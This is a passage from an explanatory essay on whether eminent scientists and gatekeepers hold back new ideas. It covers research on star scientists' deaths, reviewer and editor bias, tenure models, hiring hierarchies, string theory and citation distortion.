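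The outsiders who moved in were not necessarily a new generation, although Li and colleagues treat the study as confirmation of Planck. A fifty-year-old immunologist who turned to yeast genetics would count as an outsider, just as a thirty-year-old would. Most of the outsiders had already published elsewhere, and only about 1 percent of the papers came from identifiable authors who had never published before.

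One result does suggest some generational change. After a star's death, papers rose by 23 percent among authors who later joined the national academies of science or medicine, or became investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a prestigious private funder. The increase among other authors was 7 percent. Rising scientists were therefore especially likely to take advantage of the opening, though others did too.

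### Sudden deaths

Of the 452 stars, 229 died after a long illness and 185 died suddenly, for example from heart attacks or in car and plane crashes. The sudden deaths are a cleaner test because a star who expects to die may have time to choose successors and establish them in the subfield, which Azoulay and colleagues call "intellectual estate planning". A long illness may also slow the star's work well before the recorded date of death.

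| Papers by non-collaborators | After an expected death | After a sudden death |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | +14% | +3% (could be chance) |
| Top 1 percent by citations | +40% | +36% |

In the top row, the cleaner test shows almost no overall increase, which casts some doubt on the headline result. But splitting the sample makes the estimates less precise. By a rough calculation from the published margins of error, the true effect of a sudden death could be anywhere from a fall of 7 percent to a rise of 13 percent, and the difference between the two kinds of death may be due to chance.

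In the bottom row, highly cited papers increased by about the same amount in both groups. The gap in the totals comes from less-cited work, which seems to have declined after sudden deaths. The claim that a star's death leads to more highly cited work by other people is therefore better supported than the claim that it leads to more work overall.

The stress of being challenged by newcomers may also have helped to kill some of the stars, in which case a change in the subfield would have caused the death. Heart attacks are the deaths that stress most plausibly causes, so Azoulay and colleagues removed the 14 percent of stars who had died of one. Without them, the estimated rise was slightly larger, at 10 percent.

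### Younger stars left the bigger gap

Azoulay and colleagues found that papers by non-collaborators rose by 11 percent when a star died before the age of 61, but by only 1 percent, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when the star was 61 or older. This is the opposite of what "one funeral at a time" implies if taken literally, which is that the deaths of the oldest scientists bring the biggest change.

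The comparison group may explain some of the difference between the age groups. A star who dies at 70 is matched with living stars of about the same age, many of whom will soon retire or slow down. If outsiders move into those stars' subfields too, the subfields of dead and living stars will look alike, even if older stars had kept outsiders out until they left. Outsiders may also start moving in early when they see that a star's career is nearly over. This difference falls slightly short of the usual standard for statistical significance, so it would be unwise to conclude that older stars have no effect.

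Even so, the result fits better with the idea that people avoid competing with an eminent scientist who has many productive years left, and it does not support the popular picture of an elderly establishment holding back the young. The star's time in the subfield also made little difference. Deaths of stars who had worked in a subfield for more than seven years led to a rise of 10 percent, compared with 6 percent for more recent arrivals.

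### Do stars stay on top for too long?

In a 2018 draft, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that leading scientists "tend to hold on to their exalted position a bit too long". They added that such scientists were very unlikely to be bad for science overall, given their achievements. The published article's abstract does not include the sentence about staying too long and describes the implications for society as ambiguous.

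The more cautious version seems right, because the evidence on whether the eminent scientists had fallen behind is mixed. Subfields that had been relatively quiet in the five years before the death gained 14 percent, compared with 7 percent for busier ones. That looks like stagnation under an established leader.

But the researchers also compared the age of the ideas in the star's recent papers with the age of those in other people's papers on the same subject, using three different measures, for the more highly cited half of the stars. On all three, the rise was larger where the star had been ahead of the subfield. On one measure, it was 21 percent where the star was ahead and 7 percent where the star was level or behind. If out-of-date leaders were the main problem, the rise should have been largest where the star was behind.

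It is also unclear how much science as a whole gained. Outsiders who write more papers in a dead star's subfield may write fewer elsewhere. To test this, Azoulay and colleagues followed scientists who had published in the star's subfields before the death but had never worked with the star. The total number of papers these scientists published and the number of grants they won hardly changed afterwards. The researchers infer that the extra work in the star's subfields replaced work that people would have done in other areas.

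This is plausible, since researchers have limited time and money, but the test is weaker than the article implies. It excludes everyone who entered a subfield only after the star's death, and they account for most of the increase. Selecting people because they had entered would have biased the comparison, but leaving them out means that nobody has measured whether their total output rose. The margin of error also includes both a fall of 11 percent and a rise of 13 percent, so the test could easily have missed a modest real increase.

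If the entrants moved their work from other subfields, the overall benefit depends on what they would have done otherwise. A highly cited paper on yeast is less of a gain if its author gave up an equally good project on fruit flies. The study does not measure what those other subfields lost.

### Beyond American biomedicine

All 452 stars worked in the United States, and the researchers could identify authors only if they held posts at American medical schools or had received NIH funding. They would therefore have counted a star's collaborator in Germany or at a drug company as a non-collaborator. If these collaborators published less in the field after the star's death, as other collaborators did, the true increase among non-collaborators was slightly larger than the study reports.

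The main data stop in 2006, which leaves only three years of evidence for stars who died in 2003, as Herskowitz did. Azoulay and colleagues repeated the year-by-year analysis with data up to 2012 and got much the same result, although they could no longer reliably identify collaborators in the later years. Biomedical research has changed since then, and the study cannot show whether a star's death would have the same effect today.

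Other disciplines may well behave differently. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that insiders are more likely to take over in fields like particle physics, where research depends on a few very expensive machines and somebody has to decide who may use them. Where people work alone or in very small groups, as in pure mathematics, newcomers may face fewer obstacles. The researchers could test this only indirectly, by looking at subfields that rely on large clinical trials, which also need costly shared infrastructure. The rise there was 9 percent, about the same as elsewhere, but these made up only a tenth of the subfields and the estimate is imprecise.

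Nobody seems to have repeated the study in another discipline or country, although a little-known attempt may exist. The closest work to an extension is *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (2023), which reuses the data on subfields and star deaths to study how attention to scientific ideas collapses. It only adjusts for the deaths as a background factor, so it does not independently test the original finding. Until someone does, applying the 8.6 percent figure to physics, economics or computer science would be guesswork.

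## What keeps outsiders away while the eminent scientist is active?

Most of the outsiders who entered a star's subfield after the star died were already publishing elsewhere, so in principle they could have entered sooner. The star may have blocked them, or they may have chosen not to compete with someone so well known. The star's colleagues may instead have controlled funding and journals, or the subfield may have been so tightly knit that outsiders did not expect to be welcome. Azoulay and colleagues looked for signs of each explanation by checking which subfields changed most after a star's death.

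### Deliberate blocking

The stars were seldom in a position to block outsiders' grants or papers, though Zollman told Undark that it is "very comforting to imagine there's some evildoer behind the scenes" when a journal rejects your paper. Only three of the 452 stars sat on the NIH panels that judge grant applications during their last five years, and another three edited journals. When Azoulay and colleagues left these six out, the results hardly changed.

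Formal power therefore cannot explain the rise in outsiders' papers. Stars could still have used informal influence that could not be observed in the study, such as harsh anonymous reviews. But the American Economic Association's *Scientific progress one funeral at a time* (2019) reports that Azoulay and his co-authors do not believe stars turn newcomers away on purpose, and think instead that people with different ideas stay away without being told to.

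### The outsider's choice

Suppose an immunologist has time for one new project. She can stay in her own field or try an idea on a problem in yeast genetics that a famous geneticist dominates. In the invented figures below, her expected gain is the chance of success multiplied by the value of success, minus the cost of the work.

| Project | Chance of success | Value | Cost | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
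| Immunology | 60% | 50 | 15 | 15 |
| Yeast genetics, star active | 30% | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| Yeast genetics, star gone | 40% | 100 | 20 | 20 |

For example, an immunologist with an idea about genetics might stay in immunology while an eminent geneticist is active because she doubts that anyone will pay attention to her. Once the geneticist has died, she might think her chances are better and move into genetics, even though nobody ever turned her away and her idea has not improved.

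She enters yeast genetics once her chance of success there passes 35 percent, the point at which both projects are worth 15. Someone who starts at 10 percent will still stay away after a ten-point improvement, and someone who starts at 50 percent will have entered already. A death therefore changes the decisions only of people near 35 percent, which may be one reason the overall rise was under 9 percent.

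This simple account doesn't explain why the increase in papers after a star's death was largest among the most highly cited ones. If a star lowered everyone's chances equally, people with very valuable ideas would enter anyway, and the extra papers after a death would mostly come from ideas that had not quite been worth pursuing. Deterrence can explain the larger increase in highly cited papers only if stars discourage ambitious or unorthodox projects more than routine ones. That seems plausible, since a controversial idea takes more effort to get noticed, but nobody has tested it directly.

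### Did more eminent stars leave bigger openings?

If a star's eminence deters outsiders, outside work should increase most after the most eminent stars die. Azoulay and colleagues split the subfields at the median on four measures of eminence and estimated the change in papers by non-collaborators in each half.

| Measure of the star's eminence | Less eminent half | More eminent half |
|---|---|---|
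| Papers published | +6% | +12% |
| Citations | +4% | +13% |
| NIH funding | +1% | +18% |
| Share of the subfield's papers | +7% | +13% |

All four comparisons favour deterrence, but they overlap, because scientists with more grants also tend to publish more and be cited more. By a rough calculation from the published margins of error, only the funding gap is hard to explain by chance.

Funding is also the hardest of the four measures to interpret. When a scientist with very large grants dies, the NIH can give the money to other people, and some of it may go to those working on similar problems. In that case outsiders could be entering the field for the money, whatever they thought of the star.

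Even a gap well outside the margin of error would only be a correlation. Deaths occurred more or less at random across these subfields, but large grants were not randomly assigned to stars, so subfields with well-funded leaders may differ from others in many ways. This limitation applies to all the study's other comparisons between types of subfield.

The researchers did not ask newcomers why they had entered. Undark points out that some may not have known the star was dead, and that journal editors who were receiving fewer papers from the star's circle may have accepted more from other people. Editors could have done this even if outsiders' decisions had not changed. But their choices seem unlikely to account for much of the rise, since the subfields are tiny and a general journal can fill the space with a paper on something else.

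Grant applications provide some evidence that people hold back. In a 2016 study described by Undark, the NIH and the National Science Foundation examined why older scientists received so much more grant money than younger ones. The younger scientists had simply applied less often. They may have thought their chances were poor, but they may also have had fewer projects ready. Anyone who studies only grant panels' decisions will miss people who never apply.

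### Tightly knit subfields

Some subfields stayed hard to enter after the star died. To find out why, Azoulay and colleagues focused on the more highly cited half of the stars, whose deaths had brought in most of the newcomers. They measured how closely the papers in each subfield resembled the star's own in wording and keywords, and what share of their references were to other papers in the same subfield. They also calculated the clustering coefficient, which measures how cliquish a group of co-authors is.

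To calculate this coefficient, one takes each author in turn and lists every possible pair of that author's co-authors. The coefficient is the share of these pairs who have also written with each other:

C = pairs who have written together / all pairs

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla have all written papers with one another, while Dev has written only with Ana. Ana's three co-authors form three pairs, of which only Ben and Carla have written together. Ben's co-authors, Ana and Carla, form one pair, and Carla's, Ana and Ben, form another. Both of these pairs have written together. Dev has only one co-author and so adds no pairs. Three of the five pairs have written together, so C = 3/5 = 0.6. C would be 0 if the other three had each written only with Ana, and 1 if all four had written with one another.

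The table shows the change in papers by non-collaborators after a star's death, with results on the star's colleagues and on the subfield side by side.

| Feature of the subfield | Median or lower | Above the median |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of wording and keywords | +22% | +7% |
| References to the same subfield | +17% | +10% |
| Clustering coefficient | +14% | +7% |
| Editorials by the star's collaborators | +16% | +9% |
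| Collaborators on NIH panels | +14% | −8% |
| Collaborators' share of NIH funding | +19% | +9% |

More outsiders entered loosely knit subfields than tightly knit ones by all three measures of coherence (the first three rows). The difference was largest for wording and keywords, at 22 percent against 7 percent. Azoulay and colleagues report that none of the three gaps is statistically significant by the usual standard, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

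Even if the pattern is real, a closed community is only one possible explanation. A subfield whose papers all use the same specialised vocabulary may require techniques that take years to learn, and researchers often teach these in person without fully writing them down. An outsider would struggle there even if the insiders were welcoming.

### The colleagues who stay

The bottom half of the table shows whether surviving collaborators can protect a subfield on the star's behalf. Fewer outsiders entered where collaborators wrote more editorials, held more panel seats or received a larger share of the subfield's grants. Azoulay and colleagues describe this as the star's influence continuing after death.

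The result for NIH panels is the only one in which outside work fell, but it is imprecise because only about 9 percent of the subfields in this comparison had an above-median number of collaborators on panels. The true change could be anywhere from a fall of about 23 percent to a rise of about 11 percent.

The editorial measure is even cruder. The researchers had no usable lists of journal editors for the whole period, so they counted the editorials and comments that collaborators had written. When they tried this method on the stars who had died, everyone with at least five editorials had been a journal editor, but only two of the sixteen with one to four had been. A collaborator who wrote a couple of editorials may therefore have had no say over what a journal published.

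The collaborators published about a fifth less in the subfield after the death, which also fits poorly with the idea that they kept outsiders out of it. Both could be true if a few senior collaborators kept their seats and grants while many others moved away from the subfield, but the study does not show this.

The comparisons by eminence therefore support deterrence, while those by coherence and by colleagues' positions, weak as they are, point towards reproduction.

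### What grant reviewers do

Reviewers on a panel can favour familiar work. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Danielle Li (2017) found that NIH panel members were biased towards projects in their own area but also better at judging them.

A reviewer may support a project close to their own work out of loyalty or because it is good, and these two effects are hard to separate. Li treated applicants as close to a reviewer if that reviewer had cited their work. Permanent members of a review panel had more influence over its decisions than temporary members. If two equally good applicants are close to the same number of reviewers, but one is close to more permanent members, any advantage for that applicant suggests bias.

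The method depends on the applicants being equally good, and the appendix to *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* reports that the groups were statistically similar in quality. In *When the Experts Are Biased*, an account of an earlier version of the study, Love reports that each additional permanent member close to an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by about 3 percent.

Excluding these reviewers would lower the quality of the research the NIH funds by about 3 percent, according to the American Economic Association's summary of Li's work. Li concluded that the benefits of expertise slightly outweighed the harm from bias.

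That calculation covers only people who applied. Li told Love that researchers who expect bias may put less effort into their work and their applications. She also told the American Economic Association that a field which looks like an old boys' club may put some students off entering it. Even a modest bias on panels can therefore lower outsiders' expectations, so that fewer of them apply.

Panels can also be hard on unfamiliar proposals without favouring friends. In *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?*, 369 evaluators from seven universities scored 97 projects, then saw scores they believed came from other evaluators. They lowered their own scores after seeing critical ones more often than they raised them after seeing favourable ones. One sceptic may therefore hurt a proposal more than one enthusiast helps it, which would put any proposal that divides opinion at a disadvantage. It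 made no measurable difference whether the other evaluators worked in a similar field.

### What journal editors do

The best-known study of editors seemed to support Li's conclusion. In *Networks and Productivity*, Brogaard, Engelberg and Parsons (2014) examined more than 50,000 articles in 30 economics and finance journals and compared how much each university published in a journal when one of its academics was the editor and when none was. For example, Harvard had an editor at *Econometrica* from 1996 to 1999 but not in the three years before. Universities published about twice as many papers in a journal while one of their academics was its editor.

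In a 2012 draft, Brogaard et al. reported that papers by editors' colleagues received roughly 10 to 20 percent more citations than other papers in the same journal and year. Favouritism should have led to weaker papers, so they inferred that editors were using private knowledge to find good work that a less informed editor would have considered too risky.

However, the extra papers came largely from the editors. Ductor and Visser (2022), in *Network Effects or Rent Extraction?*, studied the editorial boards of 106 economics journals between 1990 and 2011. A department published 27 percent more in a journal while one of its members was on the board, and board members wrote or co-wrote 73 percent of the extra papers. When they used nearly the same journals as the 2014 study, board members accounted for essentially all of the extra papers.

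In the larger sample, departmental colleagues did publish about 11 percent more papers without a board member as co-author. But these papers were cited neither more nor less than before, so Ductor and Visser found no sign that editors were identifying overlooked good papers or lowering their standards for colleagues. Papers that board members wrote alone doubled in number and received about 23 percent fewer citations. The case that editors know more about their colleagues' work is therefore much weaker than it looked in 2014.

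In *Clubs and Networks in Economics Reviewing*, Carrell, Figlio and Lusher (2024) studied submissions to the *Journal of Human Resources*. They found that authors who had attended the same doctoral programme as the editor, or had worked with the editor, were more likely to avoid a desk rejection, which is when an editor turns down a paper without sending it to reviewers. In a 2023 version, Carrell and colleagues reported some evidence that published papers by authors with closer ties to the editor later received fewer citations, which suggests favouritism rather than inside knowledge.

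Teo (2026), in *Submissions Related to Editors' Research Are More Likely to Succeed*, found a similar advantage for papers close to an editor's own interests at four leading economics journals, but explained it differently. Teo and colleagues used reviewers' reports to estimate the papers' quality, and concluded that authors were sending their work to editors who would appreciate it. More productive scholars were especially likely to do so. Here too, much of the selection happens before a gatekeeper makes any decision, because authors choose where to submit.

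Other research suggests that editors have little influence over the subjects their journals cover. Önder, Popov and Schweitzer (2021), in *Leadership in Scholarship*, found that new editors of the *American Economic Review* did not impose their own preferences for topics. Krieger, Myers and Stern (2025), in *How Important Is Editorial Gatekeeping?*, reached a similar conclusion about top biomedical journals, which are closer to the fields in which the deceased star scientists worked. The journals' stated missions and the overall supply of and demand for topics explained the vast majority of the variation in what they published. Editors' preference for work like their own had a detectable but much smaller effect.

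These findings make it unlikely that editors keep whole topics out of journals. We can infer less from them about the outsiders who entered after a star's death, because those outsiders mostly worked on the subfield's existing problems and brought in ideas from elsewhere. If an editor published many papers on yeast but rejected unfamiliar approaches to it, a study of topics would not detect the bias.

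Editors do not always favour established names. In a working paper on leading economics journals, Card and DellaVigna found signs that referees and editors try to support less prolific authors. They considered whether prolific authors' papers are cited more than they deserve, which would make the journals look tougher on these authors than they are, but a survey gave no indication of this.

### When gatekeeping helps

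Li's results make a reasonable case for letting insiders judge work close to their own. But researchers usually measure the quality of a paper or grant by later citations, and many of those come from the same community as the reviewers. If that community undervalues an unfamiliar approach, the approach will get poor reviews and few citations, so rejecting it will look like good judgement.

Azoulay and colleagues suggest that gatekeeping may be most useful when a field is new, because shared assumptions and methods let people build on one another's work. Scientists may also be more willing to take risks in founding a field if they expect to shape it. But people who gain that influence can later discourage others, and Azoulay told the American Economic Association that the contributors who are blocked today will later block others.

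## How do hiring, promotion and citation keep an approach dominant?

Hiring and citation can keep an approach dominant after its founders have gone, even if each evaluator is only slightly unfair. Outsiders will find it hard to tell when this is happening, because a field that has found the right answer will also hire people who accept it and cite the papers that established it.

### Beetles and tenure

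In the 1950s and 1960s, entomologists at the University of Chicago put two species of flour beetle into jars of flour and expected the fitter species to win. One species always died out, but it was not always the less fit one. Flour beetles eat eggs and are more likely to eat the other species' eggs than their own, so whichever species gained a lead in numbers tended to increase it.

*Beetles*, by the economists Akerlof and Michaillat (2017), applies the same reasoning to tenure, the permanent post that senior academics grant or refuse to junior ones. In its model, one of two paradigms describes the world better, but nobody knows which. Tenured scientists train students, who adopt their adviser's paradigm and keep it for life. A randomly chosen tenured scientist then judges each student's case for tenure. Candidates from the better paradigm tend to produce better research, but quality also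 depends on luck and skill, so even a fair evaluator will make mistakes.

The power of the tenure test is the probability that an unbiased evaluator would deny tenure to a candidate from the worse paradigm, just as power in statistics is the probability of rejecting a false hypothesis. α is the probability that the same evaluator would deny tenure to a candidate from the better paradigm. The gap between power and α measures how well tenure decisions distinguish between the two paradigms.

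Akerlof and Michaillat then add a bias, ε. Evaluators are more likely by ε to promote someone from their own paradigm, and less likely by ε to promote someone from the other. Both camps are equally biased. The worse paradigm can survive only if

power − α < 2ε

The left side is the advantage of better research, and the right side is the largest handicap that bias can impose. This happens when nearly every evaluator belongs to the worse paradigm, so that paradigm's candidates gain ε and their rivals lose ε.

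Even then, the outcome depends on how many tenured scientists hold the better paradigm at the start. It loses if their share is below

σ* = ½ × [1 − (power − α) / 2ε]

In the invented example below, an unbiased evaluator would turn down 40 percent of candidates from the better paradigm, the bias is 10 percentage points, and 10 percent of tenured scientists hold the better paradigm at the start.

| | Low power | High power |
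|---|---|---|
| Power of the tenure test | 50% | 70% |
| Power minus α | 10 points | 30 points |
| Better-paradigm candidates who get tenure | 52% | 52% |
| Worse-paradigm candidates who get tenure | 58% | 38% |
| Better paradigm's share after one generation | 9% | 13% |
| Eventual fate of the worse paradigm | Persists | Dies out |

A better-paradigm candidate has a 10 percent chance of meeting a friendly evaluator, who promotes 70 percent of such candidates, and a 90 percent chance of meeting an unfriendly one, who promotes 50 percent. The overall success rate is 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 50 = 52 percent. With low power, worse-paradigm candidates do better, at 58 percent, only because most evaluators are friendly to them. The generation figures assume that every tenured scientist trains the same number of candidates and then retires.

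In the low-power case, the better paradigm must start with more than 25 percent of the tenured scientists (σ*) to win. If it had started with 30 percent, it would have won, though slowly. Starting from 10 percent, it can win only if the test's power rises above 56 percent.

In the journal version, *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences* (2018), bias changes each probability proportionally instead of by a fixed number of points. The worse paradigm can then survive when power is below α + ε/(1 + ε). With a proportional bias of one fifth, the cut-off in this example is about 57 percent, so both cases have the same outcome. Akerlof and Michaillat report that the trap remains possible when a committee makes the decision, or when scientists in the better paradigm are more biased than their rivals or train more students.

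### What the model leaves out

In this model, which paradigm wins depends on who replaces the scientists who retire. Retirement itself removes the same fraction of both camps, so it does not change their relative sizes. Many scientists could therefore leave a field without moving it towards the better paradigm, even though the model includes Planck's assumption that established scientists never change their minds.

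Akerlof and Michaillat suggest that the same favouritism could explain why outsiders published more after star scientists died. This explanation is less convincing, because losing one evaluator among many would make almost no difference in their model.

The assumption that nobody converts is also doubtful, because most geologists quickly accepted that continents move. They converted because they had new and persuasive evidence, which a low-power field lacks, so the model may describe such fields better than it describes geology.

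Akerlof and Michaillat's historical examples show two ways for power to be low. One is that nobody has the means to test the rival theories. Copernicus published his sun-centred system in 1543 and won few converts for almost a century. Astronomers could account for observations that didn't fit the old system by adding circles to it, until Galileo saw the moons of Jupiter and the phases of Venus through his telescope.

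In medicine, evidence against a dominant treatment sometimes existed but did not affect who became a senior doctor. William Halsted introduced radical mastectomy, a drastic operation for breast cancer, to the United States in 1892. In 1961 George Crile published matched figures from the Cleveland Clinic in which patients survived no longer after this operation than after much less invasive ones. Radical mastectomy still made up 86 percent of breast cancer surgery in 1968. Trainees qualified as breast surgeons by showing they could perform it, so the profession kept selecting people with a stake in the old method.

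Surgeons had some reason to want better evidence than Crile's, because matched patients can differ in ways that nobody records. But leading cancer surgeons fiercely opposed the randomised trial that would provide it. The trial went ahead, and its results, published in 1981, agreed with Crile's.

These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, because Akerlof and Michaillat picked examples in which a worse idea survived. They did not count the fields that settled on the better idea despite poor testing.

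### Where professors train

If students tend to inherit their advisers' approach, it matters how many departments train the next generation of professors. Wapman, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention*, examined the careers of 295,089 professors at 368 American universities between 2011 and 2020. About a fifth of universities had trained 80 percent of the professors with American doctorates. Five of them (Berkeley, Harvard, Michigan, Wisconsin–Madison and Stanford) had trained more than one in eight.

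Wapman and colleagues also ranked universities by prestige, counting a department as prestigious if other prestigious departments hire its graduates. Depending on the field, only 5 to 23 percent of professors worked at a university more prestigious than the one where they had trained. In most fields, this hierarchy was steeper than differences in size and output could explain. Professors from universities that trained few academics were nearly twice as likely to leave the profession in a given year, so after hiring, professors trained at a few universities became an even larger share of those who remained.

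Canadian mechanical engineering looks much the same. According to *An analysis of doctoral prestige and faculty composition*, 22 percent of the institutions trained 78 percent of the professors, and the University of Toronto trained 104 of the 1,096 whose background was known.

The figures cannot show whether the leading departments are better or merely favoured. Daniel Larremore, one of Wapman's co-authors, told Rini, the editor of *Physics Magazine*, that a system based on merit would also produce centres of excellence that train more professors. He suggested controlled trials, like those researchers have used to check whether peer review is fair.

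Even when a few universities dominate hiring, their ideas can also vary. Berkeley and Harvard may favour rival approaches, and one large department can house several. Nor does a hierarchy in hiring prevent change. Wapman and colleagues found a steep one in every broad area of study they examined, including computing, where neural networks displaced older methods within a few years. But because of this hierarchy, an approach popular in a handful of departments will soon have supporters almost everywhere, while students trained in an approach those departments neglect will struggle to find academic jobs.

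### The dispute over string theory

Critics of string theory have argued that hiring kept it dominant. The theory describes the basic constituents of matter as tiny vibrating strings, and it is the most widely studied attempt to reconcile gravity with quantum mechanics. Physicists expect its distinctive effects to appear at energies far beyond the reach of any particle accelerator, so they can't settle arguments about it by experiment, as they usually would.

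In *The Trouble with Physics* (2006), the physicist Lee Smolin argued that string theorists' control of hiring had crowded out rival approaches. By his count, American research universities had hired only three assistant professors in fifteen years who worked on other approaches to quantum gravity, all in the same research group. A young physicist who wanted a career therefore had good reason to choose string theory, whatever she thought of it. Smolin had a stake because he had helped develop loop quantum gravity, the best-known rival, but he had also worked on string theory.

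The string theorist Joseph Polchinski replied in a 2007 review, *All Strung Out?*, that much of what Smolin blamed on sociology was scientific judgement. On this view, physicists chose string theory because it was the best idea available. The theory produces gravity without assuming it. In 1996 Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa used it to calculate the entropy of certain black holes and got the answer physicists had already reached by a completely different method. Polchinski accepted that it was worth asking whether young scientists were encouraged enough to think about big questions in new ways.

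The early history of string theory supports Polchinski more than Smolin. From the mid-1970s to 1984 very few people worked on it, and John Schwarz, one of its main developers, spent those years at Caltech without a professorship. Then Schwarz and Michael Green showed that an inconsistency many physicists had expected to be fatal cancels out in some versions of the theory. Within months, leading theorists switched to string theory. A calculation that others could check was enough to win them over despite the lack of posts. Established physicists changed their minds, which cannot happen in Akerlof and Michaillat's model.

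This doesn't settle whether a challenger would have received the same hearing twenty years later, when string theorists held many more of the senior posts. Smolin's count of three appointments could reflect fair committees rejecting weaker candidates from loop quantum gravity, or string theorists favoring their own. To tell which, someone would have to compare equally good candidates from both camps, but physicists disagree about what counts as good work on quantum gravity, and that disagreement is a large part of what low power means in practice.

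### How citations accumulate

Authors often find papers through other papers' reference lists, so papers with many citations tend to get more. Suppose two equally good papers have 60 and 20 citations, and each new author chooses between them by following one of those 80 citations at random. The first paper will get about three of every four new citations. Early luck could have created this gap even if the two had started level. Researchers call this process preferential attachment. It resembles Merton's Matthew effect, but it can favour a paper by unknown authors.

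Preferential attachment can also help new work, since each citation of a good paper leads other readers to it. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argued that papers can no longer gain recognition gradually in this way when a field becomes very large. Readers who cannot keep up turn to papers that everyone knows, and authors present their own work as an addition to those papers so that reviewers can quickly see where it fits. New ideas also compete with so many others for attention that none has time to spread across the field.

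Chu and Evans tested this on 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014 in 241 subjects.

| Papers published per year | Citations to the top 0.1% of papers | Citations to the top 1% | Citations to the bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | Just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | Just over 20% |

The most-cited papers also kept their rank longer in large fields. Chu and Evans compared the ranking of each subject's 50 most-cited papers from one year to the next, using a correlation that equals 1 when the order stays the same. The predicted correlation was 0.25 for a subject with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one with 100,000. In the largest fields, papers in the top 1 percent received about as many citations each year as the year before, while papers just below that level lost about 17 percent of their annual citations each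 year.

Chu and Evans found that new papers in large fields rarely joined the most cited, and that those that did got there quickly. Papers that reached the top 0.1 percent by citations typically took nine years in a field with 1,000 papers a year, but less than a year in one with 100,000. This may favour authors who already have a large audience, although Chu and Evans did not test that.

In the supplementary information to their article, Chu and Evans followed individual authors in electrical engineering and found that the same person cited the most famous papers more often as the field grew. The size of the field when an author wrote a paper mattered at least sixteen times as much as its size when the author started out. If older researchers were simply keeping the habits of their youth, the size of the field when they started out should have mattered more. Veteran researchers were therefore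 not the cause of this trend, and replacing them with younger people would change little.

Chu and Evans acknowledge that they cannot rule out a more favourable explanation. A young field may try several directions, settle on a fruitful one and then grow because it is fruitful. The famous papers would stay on top because they deserved to, and the field's size would be a result of their quality. To address part of this problem, they adjusted for subject and calendar year. Size still seems to matter after the adjustment, but much less. A tenfold increase in papers raised the year-to-year correlation by only 0.09, compared with about 0.25 in the unadjusted figures.

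Later work confirms that the set of most-cited papers has become more stable, but does not show that this does harm. *The Gerontocratization of Science* (2024) found that the list of the 50 most-cited papers came to change less from year to year in every discipline it covered. It also found that an elite group of papers that are often cited together has become older on average and smaller relative to the whole literature.

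Researchers may keep citing a famous paper long after it has stopped shaping their work. *The changing role of cited papers over time* (2025) examined where and how authors mention highly cited papers. As these papers aged, authors tended to cite them earlier in the text and in groups with other references, which suggests that the papers were serving as general background.

Perfunctory citations, which authors pick merely to support their own claims, might make classic papers less dominant. *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (2023) proposes that authors who cite this way will choose a wider variety of papers than authors who cite only the best work they have read. The list of most-cited papers would then change more often.

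### A claim about a muscle disease

Citation counts are a poor guide to whether the cited work is right. For *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, the neurologist Steven Greenberg (2009) read every paper he could find on one claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, to learn how belief in it had spread. Many researchers believed that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein better known for its suspected role in Alzheimer's disease, and that it injures the muscle. Greenberg found 242 papers that discussed the claim, with 675 relevant citations among them.

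He first looked for citation bias, which means systematically ignoring papers whose findings conflict with a claim. Four papers had experimental data that supported the belief, and six had data that weakened or contradicted it. Three of the six, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients. The researchers found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in the other seven, although a typical sample contains thousands. The four supportive papers nevertheless received 94 percent of the citations to the ten, or about 50 each, while the other six received about two each.

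Nobody had published a criticism of the contrary results, so authors had no published grounds for ignoring them as bad experiments, even if the claim were true. Two of the neglected papers came from the same laboratory as the four famous ones, so distrust of the laboratory cannot explain the neglect. The famous papers also had serious weaknesses. They did not report how many fibres were affected, and their tests could not reliably distinguish β amyloid from the larger protein it comes from.

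Greenberg's second distortion is amplification, in which papers with no data of their own make a claim look better supported. Suppose a review cites two experiments and five later papers cite the review. Ten citation chains now lead from those five papers to the experiments, though nobody has run a new experiment. By 2007 the supportive literature contained 220,553 such chains, and 95 percent of them passed through four reviews by one research group.

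The number of citation chains exaggerates the problem because chains multiply so quickly. Direct citations give a better idea of the imbalance, with 636 supporting the claim and 21 critical of it. Amplification is also weak evidence of error, since reviews spread sound results in the same way.

The third distortion, invention, is harder to excuse. Some authors turned a hypothesis into a fact by citing it. One paper had suggested that deposits of β amyloid "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it when stating as fact that the deposits come before other damage. Of 37 citations on timing, nine were to papers that did not discuss it. Authors also treated conference abstracts as full papers.

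Authors also misreported what a paper had found, a related distortion that Greenberg calls citation diversion. One study detected neither β amyloid nor the protein it comes from in three of five patients, and found them in only a few fibres of the other two, yet three later papers cited it as confirmation.

Careless authors can also misuse references to support a true claim. Even so, anyone who relied on these references would have thought the evidence much stronger than it was. Greenberg also obtained nine successful NIH grant proposals that discussed the claim, and eight contained citation bias or invention. The grants then paid for more research that started from the same belief.

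Greenberg did no experiments to test the claim. He also had to judge what each sentence meant, although a colleague checked the text from 17 percent of the papers. The main uncertainty is how typical the case is. *Selective citation in scientific literature* found a much milder bias in research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. Papers that reported harm to health were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as those that did not. The study concluded that authority shaped this literature more than the best evidence did, but that seems too strong because a few highly cited papers heavily influenced the results.

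Lee Smolin wrote that physicists often told him Stanley Mandelstam had proved string theory free of the infinities that ruin other quantum theories of gravity. When Smolin looked up the proof, he concluded that it dealt with only one kind of infinity. A theory can be promising without a complete proof, but a student choosing a field would want to know that it was missing.

### Confirmation by close colleagues

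Agreement between laboratories is normally the best evidence against doubts about a result, but Duede and Evans (2024), in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*, argue that it becomes less informative as the laboratories grow more alike. Scientists need shared methods and training to understand and trust one another's results. But the more they share, the more likely they are to make the same mistake, and the more confident they will feel when their results agree.

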